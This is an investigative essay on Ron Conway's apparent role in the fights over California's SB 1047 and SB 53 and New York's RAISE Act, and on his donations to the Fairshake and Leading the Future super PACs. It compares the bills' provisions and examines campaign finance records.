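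Eight House Democrats opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). Many people suspected Pelosi of trying to weaken Wiener before he could run against her daughter Christine for Pelosi's House seat, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. Pelosi denied this. Her opposition gave Newsom political cover, because a Democratic governor who vetoes a safety bill with the former speaker's approval is unlikely to look disloyal to his party. She praised the veto within an hour.

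OpenAI urged Newsom to leave AI regulation to the federal government so that companies would not face different rules in every state, according to Fortune (2024). Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Transformer's opinion piece noted that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom's. KQED reported that industry insiders lobbied the governor's office heavily during the month he was considering the bill. Conway's involvement would have been part of this campaign.

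The case for Conway's influence rests on his relationship with Newsom. He reportedly helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall, and Newsom was widely thought to want to run for president, which would require a great deal of money. Stewart told White and Korte that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone in his position. The bill's popularity helps her argument a little, since it shows that Newsom was not following public opinion. A national YouGov poll found nearly 80% support, and Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording, according to Alexander, supporters and opponents had agreed on. But voters seldom choose a governor over a technical bill, so Newsom could have ignored them at little political risk even if he owed Conway nothing.

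Newsom may have vetoed the bill for fear of losing donors or to repay a favour to Conway. The fear of losing donors would apply to dozens of rich people, so it would have given him good reason to veto the bill even if Conway had not been involved. Stewart's comment supports this explanation. The only public evidence that Newsom was repaying a favour is the past donation and Alexander's inference from it.

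The veto had so many causes that removing any one of them would probably not have saved the bill. My best guess is that Conway may, at most, have made an already likely veto slightly more likely.

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If Newsom's staff had drafted a veto before Conway contacted him, Conway is very unlikely to have caused it. An aide's account of a call that changed the governor's mind would suggest that he did. Even without inside information, comparing Newsom's decisions across bills might help. If he tends to veto costly technology bills whether or not Conway takes an interest, his general outlook is enough to explain the SB 1047 veto. The most informative bills would be those on which Conway disagreed with most of the industry.

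### The expert report and SB 53

Wiener called the veto a setback "for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in a statement titled *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Prominent investors welcomed the veto, with Reid Hoffman praising Newsom's leadership and Tan thanking him. Conway pledged at the same time to work with the governor on "a responsible and safe AI regulatory framework". This is the closest he has come to a public statement on SB 1047, and it is consistent with reports that he opposed the bill.

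Newsom had promised to bring in academics to develop "common sense guardrails". One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI start-up. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which had backed the bill, told White and Korte that the choice made her sceptical that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that leaving out the people who build AI would make little sense.

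The group, led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, published its final report in June 2025. The report was more favourable to regulation than Olle had feared. The experts recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also saw value in third-party assessments, citing the principle "trust but verify", but did not endorse any particular bill. There is no public sign that Conway contributed to the report, despite his pledge.

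Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on the report. According to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the bill enacted the group's recommendations on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers. Politico's *Benioff backtracked. Is San Francisco ready to forget?* (2025) treated the bill as a compromise after SB 1047's defeat. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

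| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have annual revenue over $500 million |
| Liability | Fines of up to 10% of computing costs, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat; damages also possible | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the company's own published safety framework |
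| Audits | Yearly third-party audit from 2026 | No required audit |
| Transparency | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, plus a report on each new frontier model |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency services office within 15 days, with a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life |
| Shutdown and release | Shutdown capability, and no release at an unreasonable risk | No equivalent |

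SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most on liability. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power could have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, a very small amount for a company with revenue above $500 million. But SB 53 is easier to enforce in ordinary cases because it allows fines even when no harm has occurred, for example when a company fails to publish required information.

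SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law. Developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risk and follow what they publish, but they decide how strict to be. SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether their precautions were reasonable. The two have fairly similar transparency requirements, but SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the public has to rely much more on the companies' own accounts. The expert group had favoured outside assessment, so SB 53 is weaker on this point than the advice behind it.

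Newsom signed a frontier safety law within a year of vetoing SB 1047. This weakens the claim in Transformer's opinion piece that his stated wish for better legislation was a transparent attempt at misdirection. Alexander had also expected nothing to come of that wish. However, the new law isn't the one Newsom said he wanted, because it too applies only to very large models and leaves out the smaller ones he had warned about. The changes that mattered were lower costs and less liability for developers, as the industry had asked.

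It is not known whether Conway asked for those changes. While SB 53 was still before the legislature, Capitol Weekly wrote that it was easy to imagine his influence "playing big" if the bill reached Newsom, but it said it didn't know what effect he might have and didn't report his position on the bill. He doesn't appear to have taken a prominent public position on SB 53 or on California's 2026 AI bills. If he opposed SB 53, Newsom's decision to sign it would weaken the theory that Newsom vetoes bills Conway dislikes. His objection to SB 1047 was probably to its liability or audit provisions if he accepted SB 53's mandatory disclosure.

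### Wiener's race for Congress

Wiener's political career continued after the fight over SB 1047, whatever Conway may have said to him. He got SB 53 into law and entered the 2026 race for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi then announced her retirement, and her daughter chose to run for Wiener's state Senate seat rather than for the House. Wiener's rivals in the House race included Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive and an early employee of the payments company Stripe.

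Opposition to SB 1047 did not always cause a lasting break with its author, Wiener. The Intercept (2026) reported that Tan, one of the bill's most public opponents, was among the technology donors backing Wiener in the race, along with Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Both men also opposed proposed taxes on the wealthy. Jeremy Mack, whose organisation tracks corporate spending in San Francisco politics, said that they probably saw their support as "political investments that they expect a return on". Many such donors had come to support Wiener years earlier because of housing, and AI was only one of several issues for them.

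Conway could have made the same calculation, but no established record shows that he supported or opposed Wiener in this race. FEC records can show whether he gave directly, since federal campaigns must name anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle. A gift to Wiener would be evidence against the story of a career-ending threat, though the two could have reconciled. A gift to a rival would support the story only weakly, because Conway might have preferred the rival for other reasons. In California, the top two candidates in the June primary advance to the general election regardless of party, so the seat won't be decided until the vote on 3 November 2026.

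## The investors' letter against New York's RAISE Act

On 29 May 2025, Ron and Topher Conway signed a letter about the RAISE Act, a New York state bill on frontier model safety, addressed to Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie and Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins. Copies went to the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The letter is the most detailed argument about an AI bill known to carry Ron Conway's name. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) includes the full text.

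Thirty people and one firm, DCG, signed the letter. Ten of the people are from USV, a New York venture firm, and two are co-founders of the glasses company Warby Parker. The drafter's name isn't public. Conway endorsed the arguments but probably didn't write them. USV's ten signatures make it a more likely source than SV Angel, which is based in San Francisco. The names also run in two alphabetical sequences, with the Conways near the top of the second, so the Conways may have signed after a first group did.

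The investors praised the aim of AI safety, offered to help improve the RAISE Act, and urged legislators to reconsider its "auditing and liability provisions". They didn't ask legislators to defeat the bill, so their request was milder than that of the venture capitalists who had wanted SB 1047 vetoed. SB 1047 also had yearly audits and large fines, so the letter is consistent with the guess that Conway objected to those parts of the California bill, but a joint letter about a different bill can't confirm it.

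### What the bill required in May 2025

On that date, the Senate's version was still the original, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The Assembly had amended its version on 16 May. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *consider calling the ny governor about the raise act*, describes an amended draft with the same audit requirement and several other provisions from the Senate text, so the two versions were probably similar.

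The duties applied to "large developers", meaning companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, also counted. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

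Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep detailed records of its tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to be caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through serious crimes that a model carried out with little human involvement.

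The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit report, and tell the attorney general within 72 hours about safety incidents, such as theft of a model or a critical failure of its controls, that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek fines of up to 5% of the developer's total computing costs for frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones. Unlike SB 1047, the bill let the state seek these fines without showing harm or an imminent threat.

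### The objections to audits

The investors' best argument was that few people were qualified to do the audits. They called the supply of independent AI auditors "nascent at best" and predicted bottlenecks. The bill set no licence or qualification for auditors and required only that they follow "best practices", which barely existed for this kind of work. The bill also gave the industry little time to develop them, since the audit requirement would have begun 90 days after the governor signed it.

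But few audits would have been needed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), an analysis of the version that passed two weeks later, identified a handful of companies as the likely targets, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. New York didn't need a large auditing industry for perhaps five clients a year. It would have been harder to find auditors who understood frontier models and had no ties to the companies that train them. So the shortage was a good reason to delay the requirement or set standards for auditors first, but a weaker reason to drop it.

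The investors also claimed that audits would delay "critical development cycles" and give auditors "immense power to dictate product development". Under the Senate text, a developer would not have needed an auditor's approval to train or release anything. The auditor would have checked the company's compliance with the law once a year, listed any failures, and recommended improvements. A bad report could have led the attorney general to sue, so auditors would have had some indirect influence. Any delay to a release would more likely have come from the testing and safeguards the bill required beforehand.

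The investors' claim that audits would favour large corporations over start-ups has the same weakness as NVCA's complaint about SB 1047. By their own figures, New York City had more than 2,000 AI start-ups, and its AI companies had raised over $27 billion since 2019. That averages roughly $13.5 million each, far below the $100 million threshold.

A few very well-funded new labs are the exception. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by Ilya Sutskever that isn't thought to have revenue but may be doing very large training runs. Audits and fines would burden such a company more than Google. The investors would have had a better case if they had written about these labs instead of start-ups in general.

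### Open-source developers and a worked example

The letter's strongest language is about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The signatories predicted a "crushing burden" and wrote that liability and audits would make it very difficult, "if not impossible", for individuals and small teams to contribute to and release open models.

Suppose a large lab spends $150 million training an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A ten-person New York start-up downloads the model, spends $2 million on computing power to fine-tune it for insurance claims, and publishes the result. Does the start-up become a large developer under the RAISE Act?

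The Senate text doesn't make clear whether the lab's original training would count when deciding if the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. This doesn't matter for the start-up, because the bill also set a threshold for the company's own spending on training frontier models. The start-up spent $2 million, or 2% of that threshold, so the bill would not have required it to undergo an audit or write a protocol, and it would not have faced fines. Downloading the model would not have transferred the lab's duties to the start-up either. Those duties passed to a new owner only if the lab gave up all its intellectual property rights, and an open licence normally leaves ownership with the lab.

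If a start-up had trained a small model on a large model's outputs, a process called distillation, the small model could have counted as a frontier model, but the start-up would still have needed to spend $100 million to count as a large developer. The American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, warned in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the law would cover distilled models costing just $5 million. In the version that passed, the $5 million figure only affected which of a large developer's models the law covered.

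The same group claimed that "every startup will eventually be covered" as training becomes more efficient. But a company could then train a model of the same size for less, which would make a fixed threshold of $100 million harder to reach. More start-ups would have reached it only if their spending grew.

The investors could have made a better version of the open-source objection. Small teams depend on large companies to release open models. A company that publishes a model can't control how strangers alter it, yet the Senate text required it to test for misuse and modification. The company could also be responsible for harm someone else caused if its own activities had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". It might therefore be safest for the company to stop publishing its best models.

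The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and academics, made this argument to the same legislative leaders on 10 June. In its summary of the letter, it warned of liability for "downstream uses they cannot control" and said the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York. That probably overstates the effect, since a developer could still publish a model after reasonable testing and safeguards. The worry is still legitimate, because the start-up in the example could lose its base model even though it would have no legal duty of its own.

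### Would companies have left New York?

Finally, the investors argued that strict and uncertain rules would push AI companies to other states and countries. They gave no example of a company that had left or threatened to. Most of the start-ups they described would have had no duties under the bill, so it would have given them no reason to leave.

As with SB 1047, the large labs couldn't have avoided the RAISE Act by moving their offices, because the final June text covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". For this reason, MultiState expected the bill to create a de facto national standard. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) still said after the vote that the RAISE Act and other bills would "squander" the state's lead in AI.

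### The sponsors' replies

Bores and Gounardes argued generally that safety rules and a successful industry are compatible, though neither is known to have replied to the letter directly. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the rules to seat belts and airbags. In a statement opposing a ten-year federal block on state AI laws, the bill's backers in the New York State Senate said that rules like the RAISE Act "can ensure a thriving AI industry".

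In a later, harsher statement, Gounardes accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of "spending big money on a disinformation campaign", according to the New York State Senate. He didn't single out the investors' letter. The letter's claim about individual developers was misleading, but it was polite and conceded that the bill's purpose was good. Conway's signature is not evidence that he had paid for any campaign against the bill at that point.

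The sponsors responded by amending the bill. According to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, the Senate printed new versions on 3 June and 10 June. The 10 June version had no audit requirement and no special protection for whistleblowers. MultiState reported that Bores's office considered this protection largely unnecessary because state labour law already covered most of the same conduct. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* still listed audits among the bill's requirements after it passed, a mistake that may have prolonged the argument about them.

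The June text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also narrowed a developer's responsibility for harm caused by other people. The developer's activities now had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Fines were now capped at a flat $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing power, but raised it for those just over the $100 million threshold.

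The investors therefore got their main request within two weeks, but there isn't enough evidence to credit their letter. A coalition of technology groups had also written to oppose the bill, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it and reportedly called legislators before the vote, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*. Any of these efforts could have influenced the sponsors, or none of them, if the sponsors had already decided that audits weren't worth the fight. An email or memo from a legislator's office that cited the investors' letter would help show whether it had an effect.

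Both chambers passed the amended bill on 12 June. The vote was 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to Mowshowitz.

### What became law

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass changes to it, called chapter amendments, in a second bill. No formal rule forces the legislature to pass them, but MultiState wrote that no legislature had risked breaking such an agreement.

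Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to rewrite most of the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that her draft removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the requirement to report security incidents. The draft drew heavily on California's SB 53. Talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won a somewhat stronger version, according to City & State New York (2025). Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

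The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, according to Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026), so the stronger law may technically have been in force for about a week. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's published code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

| | Senate text on 29 May 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
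|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Third-party audit | Every year | None | None |
| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
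| Maximum fine | 5% of total computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final law fully resolves the objection to audits. It also considerably helps the labs with the strongest claim to have been disadvantaged by earlier versions, those with huge computing costs but little revenue. Under the amendment's text (New York State Senate, 2026), a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a short report on it and disclose serious incidents, but the law's fines for failing to do so apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

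Open-source developers get no specific exemption, but they benefit from much lower fines and from the end of the release ban, which was the most serious obstacle to publishing a very capable open model. As under SB 53, a large developer must still follow its own published safety framework but largely decides what goes into it.

The start-up with the fine-tuned model is in much the same position as before. The new law counts fine-tuning along with the original training, which could cause confusion when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Even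 if a court disagreed about fine-tuning, the start-up's revenue would be too low for it to be fined.

New York's rules are now so close to California's that they give a large lab little reason to leave New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York has a few extra requirements, including faster incident reports and a share of the cost of a new oversight office.

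Hochul's changes addressed many of the investors' complaints, but she was largely adopting an existing California law. That law explains her changes better than the investors' letter, which was sent to other people more than six months earlier. No public evidence connects Conway to her negotiations.

The amendment added a requirement that large developers file a statement with the new office, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5% or more, according to the text from the New York State Assembly. These lists could have revealed something about AI investors such as Conway, but any stakes SV Angel has in the big labs are probably too small to appear.

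### Audits after the RAISE Act

Supporters of audits failed to get them required in New York or California, but in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, MultiState expected safety advocates to push both states to add a requirement later. For now, New York's law only makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved in testing each new model, so a company could comply by reporting that it had used very little outside help.

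Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 and suggests that such a mandate is politically possible. The start date also addresses much of the investors' complaint, since they had objected to imposing audits "now", while the profession was so new. California's AB 1405 addresses the supply of auditors more directly by providing for a registry. This makes auditors easier to find and check, but doesn't ensure that they are competent to judge a frontier model.

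The first Illinois audits will test the investors' predictions much better than anything available in 2025 could. If developers can't find qualified auditors, or have to hold back models while they wait for one, the predictions will look correct. If a few competent firms handle the work without delaying releases, the case for having dropped New York's audits will look weak, particularly since the RAISE Act would have applied to so few companies.

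## From Fairshake to Leading the Future

Conway has also put money into campaigns over technology policy, first on cryptocurrency and then on AI. In August 2024 he broke with Fairshake, the crypto industry's network of super PACs, after it backed a Republican against a Democratic senator. A year later he joined several of the same donors in Leading the Future, which was modelled on Fairshake.

### His money in Fairshake

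Conway had a financial interest in crypto law. Gerut reported that he had invested in at least ten crypto companies, including the exchange Coinbase. In December 2023 he gave Fairshake $500,000, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake*. Other donors included Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz, and the New York firm USV. Ten USV staff later signed the letter about the RAISE Act.

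Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked hostile ones, often with ads that didn't mention crypto. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* quotes a person familiar with the approach, who told the New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

Conway's money may have gone to Fairshake's Democratic arm instead of its main committee. SomaliScan's *Conway, Ronald*, a page of republished campaign finance data, lists $500,000 from him on 19 December 2023 under the FEC number of Protect Progress. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries, describes Protect Progress as Fairshake's Democratic-facing affiliate. SomaliScan is a weak source whose list of state donations repeats many entries, but the amount and month match The Block's report. Reporters often use "Fairshake" for the whole network, so this is probably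 the same payment.

Either way, Conway contributed a small share of Fairshake's money. Its main committee took in $260.1 million in 2023 and 2024, according to the FEC, and $500,000 is about 0.2% of that.

### The email about Sherrod Brown

In mid-August 2024 Fairshake's network announced it would spend $12 million to help Bernie Moreno, a Republican, unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake's managers had reason to oppose Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized crypto, particularly after the exchange FTX collapsed.

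Conway was furious. He emailed Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong and Ripple chief executive Brad Garlinghouse, according to Gizmodo. Politico published the correspondence, and all other accounts of the quarrel draw on its report.

The timing was a large part of the problem, because Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in San Francisco the next day to discuss Democrats' views on digital assets. Schumer was trying to pass a crypto bill in the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. Conway called the announcement a "slap in the face" to Schumer and to himself, and asked the other donors, "How shortsighted and stupid can you possibly be?" He also complained, in capital letters, that nobody had warned him.

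The choice of target also mattered, because the Democrats had almost no Senate seats to spare. Conway knew Brown, too, and they had spoken during the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank the year before. In the passages the press quoted, Conway wrote about Schumer, the bill, and his own embarrassment, but didn't defend Brown's views on crypto. He said that he and the group no longer shared values and that he was finished with it.

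Conway's tactical argument was that attacking a Democrat would make it harder to get a bill from a Democratic Senate. Fairshake was betting that politicians would cooperate more if they feared an expensive campaign against them. It went ahead and eventually spent $40 million to help Moreno, who won, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. This was more than three times what it had first announced. Democrats also lost their Senate majority in that election.

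The next Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a fixed value, so the industry got a law it wanted without Brown's goodwill or Schumer's lame-duck bill. That counts against Conway's tactical argument, although nobody knows what Schumer could have passed if Fairshake had not opposed Brown. Conway's objection as a Democrat is much stronger, since the group he had funded helped remove a Democratic senator.

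### A small donor's control over a pooled fund

A super PAC's managers decide how to spend its money, and its donors have no general right to approve each target. A very large donor can still have a lot of influence, because the managers will want another cheque. Conway had little leverage of this kind, because Fairshake had $161 million in the bank in July 2024, more than 300 times what he had given.

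Giving to the Democratic arm wouldn't have solved this. Suppose the managers plan to spend $30 million on each party, and Conway gives the Democratic arm $500,000. They could then send that arm $500,000 less from the main fund and spend the difference on Moreno, a Republican, even though none of Conway's own money went to him. Conway's gift shifts the balance toward Democrats only if the managers add it to what they already planned to spend on them.

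Conway may have got his money back. SomaliScan lists a second entry of $500,000 for him at Protect Progress, on 22 October 2024, but doesn't identify it as a gift or a refund. A new gift would be very odd two months after he had broken with the group. It would also exceed the committee's total receipts for the period, which ProPublica's *Protect Progress* lists as only $250,000. The committee paid out $626,378 in the same period, enough to include a refund. One point against a refund is that SomaliScan lists this entry as a positive amount but several of Conway's others as negative. A refund still seems more likely, but the committee's itemised report would show which it was.

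### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025 with what its organisers described as more than $100 million. This was a commitment at the time, because the group had not yet filed a report of its donors. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) named its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Conway, the investor Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group's filings later showed that Brockman's wife, Anna, had contributed as much as he had.

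Transformer counted Conway among the people who launched the network. Most other reports called him a backer or supporter, and there is no evidence he helps run it. Its leaders are the political strategists Zac Moffatt, who heads a Republican digital firm, and Josh Vlasto, who has been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023. Vlasto is also a former press secretary to Schumer, the senator Conway thought Fairshake had insulted.

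The organisers said they would "organize political support and elect pro-innovation candidates at scale" and oppose candidates who didn't share their agenda. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* that they planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Conway had already opposed AI safety bills in two of those states, and New York's governor had not yet decided on the RAISE Act.

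The launch also came after the Senate removed a ten-year block on state AI laws from a larger bill earlier that year. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the block. Leading the Future has since supported candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Conway isn't known to have taken a position on the ten-year block.

Moore (2025) wrote in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that Conway "seems to have mended fences" with Andreessen and Horowitz. That is a reasonable inference from seeing the three names together again, but it doesn't explain why Conway joined, and he has given no known public explanation.

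### The parts of the network and what they disclose

The network's main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes much of it on. Its affiliates have different roles and disclosure requirements.

| Part of the network | What it does | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Raises money and funds the other groups | Donors and payments, to the FEC |
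| Think Big | Spends in races involving Democrats | Same |
| American Mission | Spends in races involving Republicans | Same |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centres; added late in the 2026 campaign | Same |
| State super PACs, announced at the launch | Spend on state elections | Donors and payments, to state regulators under each state's rules |
| Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) | Runs issue campaigns against stricter AI regulation | Generally not its donors |

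Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, shows that the main super PAC gave $500,000 to Build American AI on 9 October, and $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December. The payment to Build American AI is public only because a super PAC made it.

Groups that spend on elections without naming their donors are often called "dark money" groups. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors are closely following the crypto industry's use of such groups alongside super PACs. In May 2026, the centre, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, alleged that the super PACs Think Big and American Mission were hiding whom they paid by sending almost all of their spending through shell companies (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Super PACs must disclose these recipients as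 well as their donors. The allegation concerns only the recipients, so it gives no particular reason to doubt the list of donors.

### Conway's disclosed contribution

Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, on 21 October 2025, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which tracks the committee's FEC filings and has totals up to 14 October 2026, lists the same amount. The donation is his only known disclosed contribution to the network.

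Official totals support the figure. Think Big received $5.5 million in 2025, according to the FEC (2026), and Leading the Future reported giving it $5 million of that, which leaves exactly $500,000.

Conway has given money, but his name does not appear in the main super PAC's records. Its 2025 report gives the source of every contribution and lists neither Conway nor Lonsdale, although the organisers had announced both men as backers. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists the super PAC's donors up to 31 March 2026, and Conway is still not among them. By that date the super PAC had received $75.54 million, including interest.

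Any contribution he made to the main committee after that could not have been much above $440,000, because its total receipts had risen to only $75.98 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Bank interest probably explains most or all of the increase, since the committee had earned about $210,000 in interest by the end of 2025.

Conway's share of the network's money is small. Donors outside the network had given its federal super PACs about $75.9 million:

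| Donor | Disclosed contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and Horowitz | $50 million | 66% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | 33% |
| Ron Conway | $500,000 | 0.7% |
| Others | $350,000 | 0.5% |

Citation Needed gives a larger combined total of $80.8 million. That figure includes $5 million twice, once when Leading the Future received the money and again when the group passed it to Think Big.

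Conway's $500,000 contribution is about 2% of the $25.03 million that Think Big had raised by 14 October 2026. He appears to be its only donor apart from Leading the Future, which gave $24.5 million. Calling him Think Big's largest individual donor is true but misleading, because Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans paid for nearly everything else through Leading the Future.

The size of the gift is probably a poor measure of how strongly Conway feels about AI. He reportedly gave Fairshake the same amount, and SomaliScan lists two more $500,000 gifts from him to other federal committees in the 2023–24 election cycle. $500,000 looks like his usual contribution to a large political fund.

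Conway gave to Think Big eight weeks before Leading the Future made its first transfer to the committee. Between the two payments, on 10 December 2025, Think Big reported its first independent expenditure, $118,350 on ads against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor, who was running for Congress. Conway's contribution was the only money Think Big had received by then, so it very likely paid for those ads, though the committee could have run them on credit and paid after Leading the Future's $5 million arrived.

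Conway gave the money seven weeks before the ads, and there is no public evidence that he chose or approved the target, so this doesn't show that he wanted to attack Bores. The network could easily have paid for the ads without him. But giving to Think Big, its Democratic arm, did not guarantee that his money would help Democrats, because the group also spends against Democrats the industry dislikes.

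### What the group announced and what it disclosed

Leading the Future has repeatedly announced totals far above the amounts in its FEC filings.

| Date | Total announced by the group | Disclosed contributions from outside donors |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2025 | Over $100 million | No report yet; later filings list $25.1 million received by then |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | About $50.9 million |
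| April 2026 | Over $140 million | About $75.9 million, as of 31 March |

CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) attributed the $125 million figure to the group and named Conway among the donors. The federal super PACs evidently didn't have all of that money in their accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Leading the Future and its affiliates began 2026 with $49.6 million in cash. Their FEC reports show combined spending of under $2 million, excluding transfers to each other, so spending doesn't explain the difference.

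The gap at the end of 2025 was about $74 million. Some of it was probably money donors had promised but not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, which was the only money the main committee raised from donors that quarter, according to Axios. Brockman later backed out of giving a further $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing the New York Times. Those two sums would explain $50 million of the gap if the group had counted them by the end of 2025.

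That would still leave about $24 million, which could be money for Build American AI, contributions to state committees, or pledges from others. The group's announced totals cover its affiliates as well as the main super PAC, so they could be accurate even though the totals in FEC filings are much lower, but outsiders can't check them without a breakdown.

No public figure exists for Conway's own commitment. He may have promised exactly $500,000 and paid it within two months of the launch, or he may have promised more. The total announced at the launch weakly suggests that his commitment was small. If the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total, and Andreessen and Horowitz had promised the $50 million they went on to give, those four donors would account for nearly all of the "more than $100 million" announced.

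A gift from Conway to Build American AI, a state committee or another nonprofit wouldn't normally appear under his name in the FEC's records, and one made after 14 October 2026 would appear only in later filings. The $500,000 is therefore best treated as the minimum he gave, though it is quite possibly the whole amount, since there is no evidence of either kind of gift.

### Whether he still backs the group

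Conway has made no known statement about whether he still supports Leading the Future. CNBC's July 2026 article named him in connection with money raised by the end of 2025, so it doesn't show that he was still involved when it was published.

The lack of a second disclosed contribution isn't good evidence that he has left. His illness could explain it, and most of the other named backers haven't made a second one either.

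Conway's break with Fairshake became public because an angry email he sent to several prominent people leaked. No similar message about Leading the Future has come to light, although about half of the network's election spending has supported Republicans. He may not mind this time, since Fairshake also supported both parties and he gave to it anyway. He objected when Fairshake targeted a Democratic senator at a particularly bad moment without telling him.

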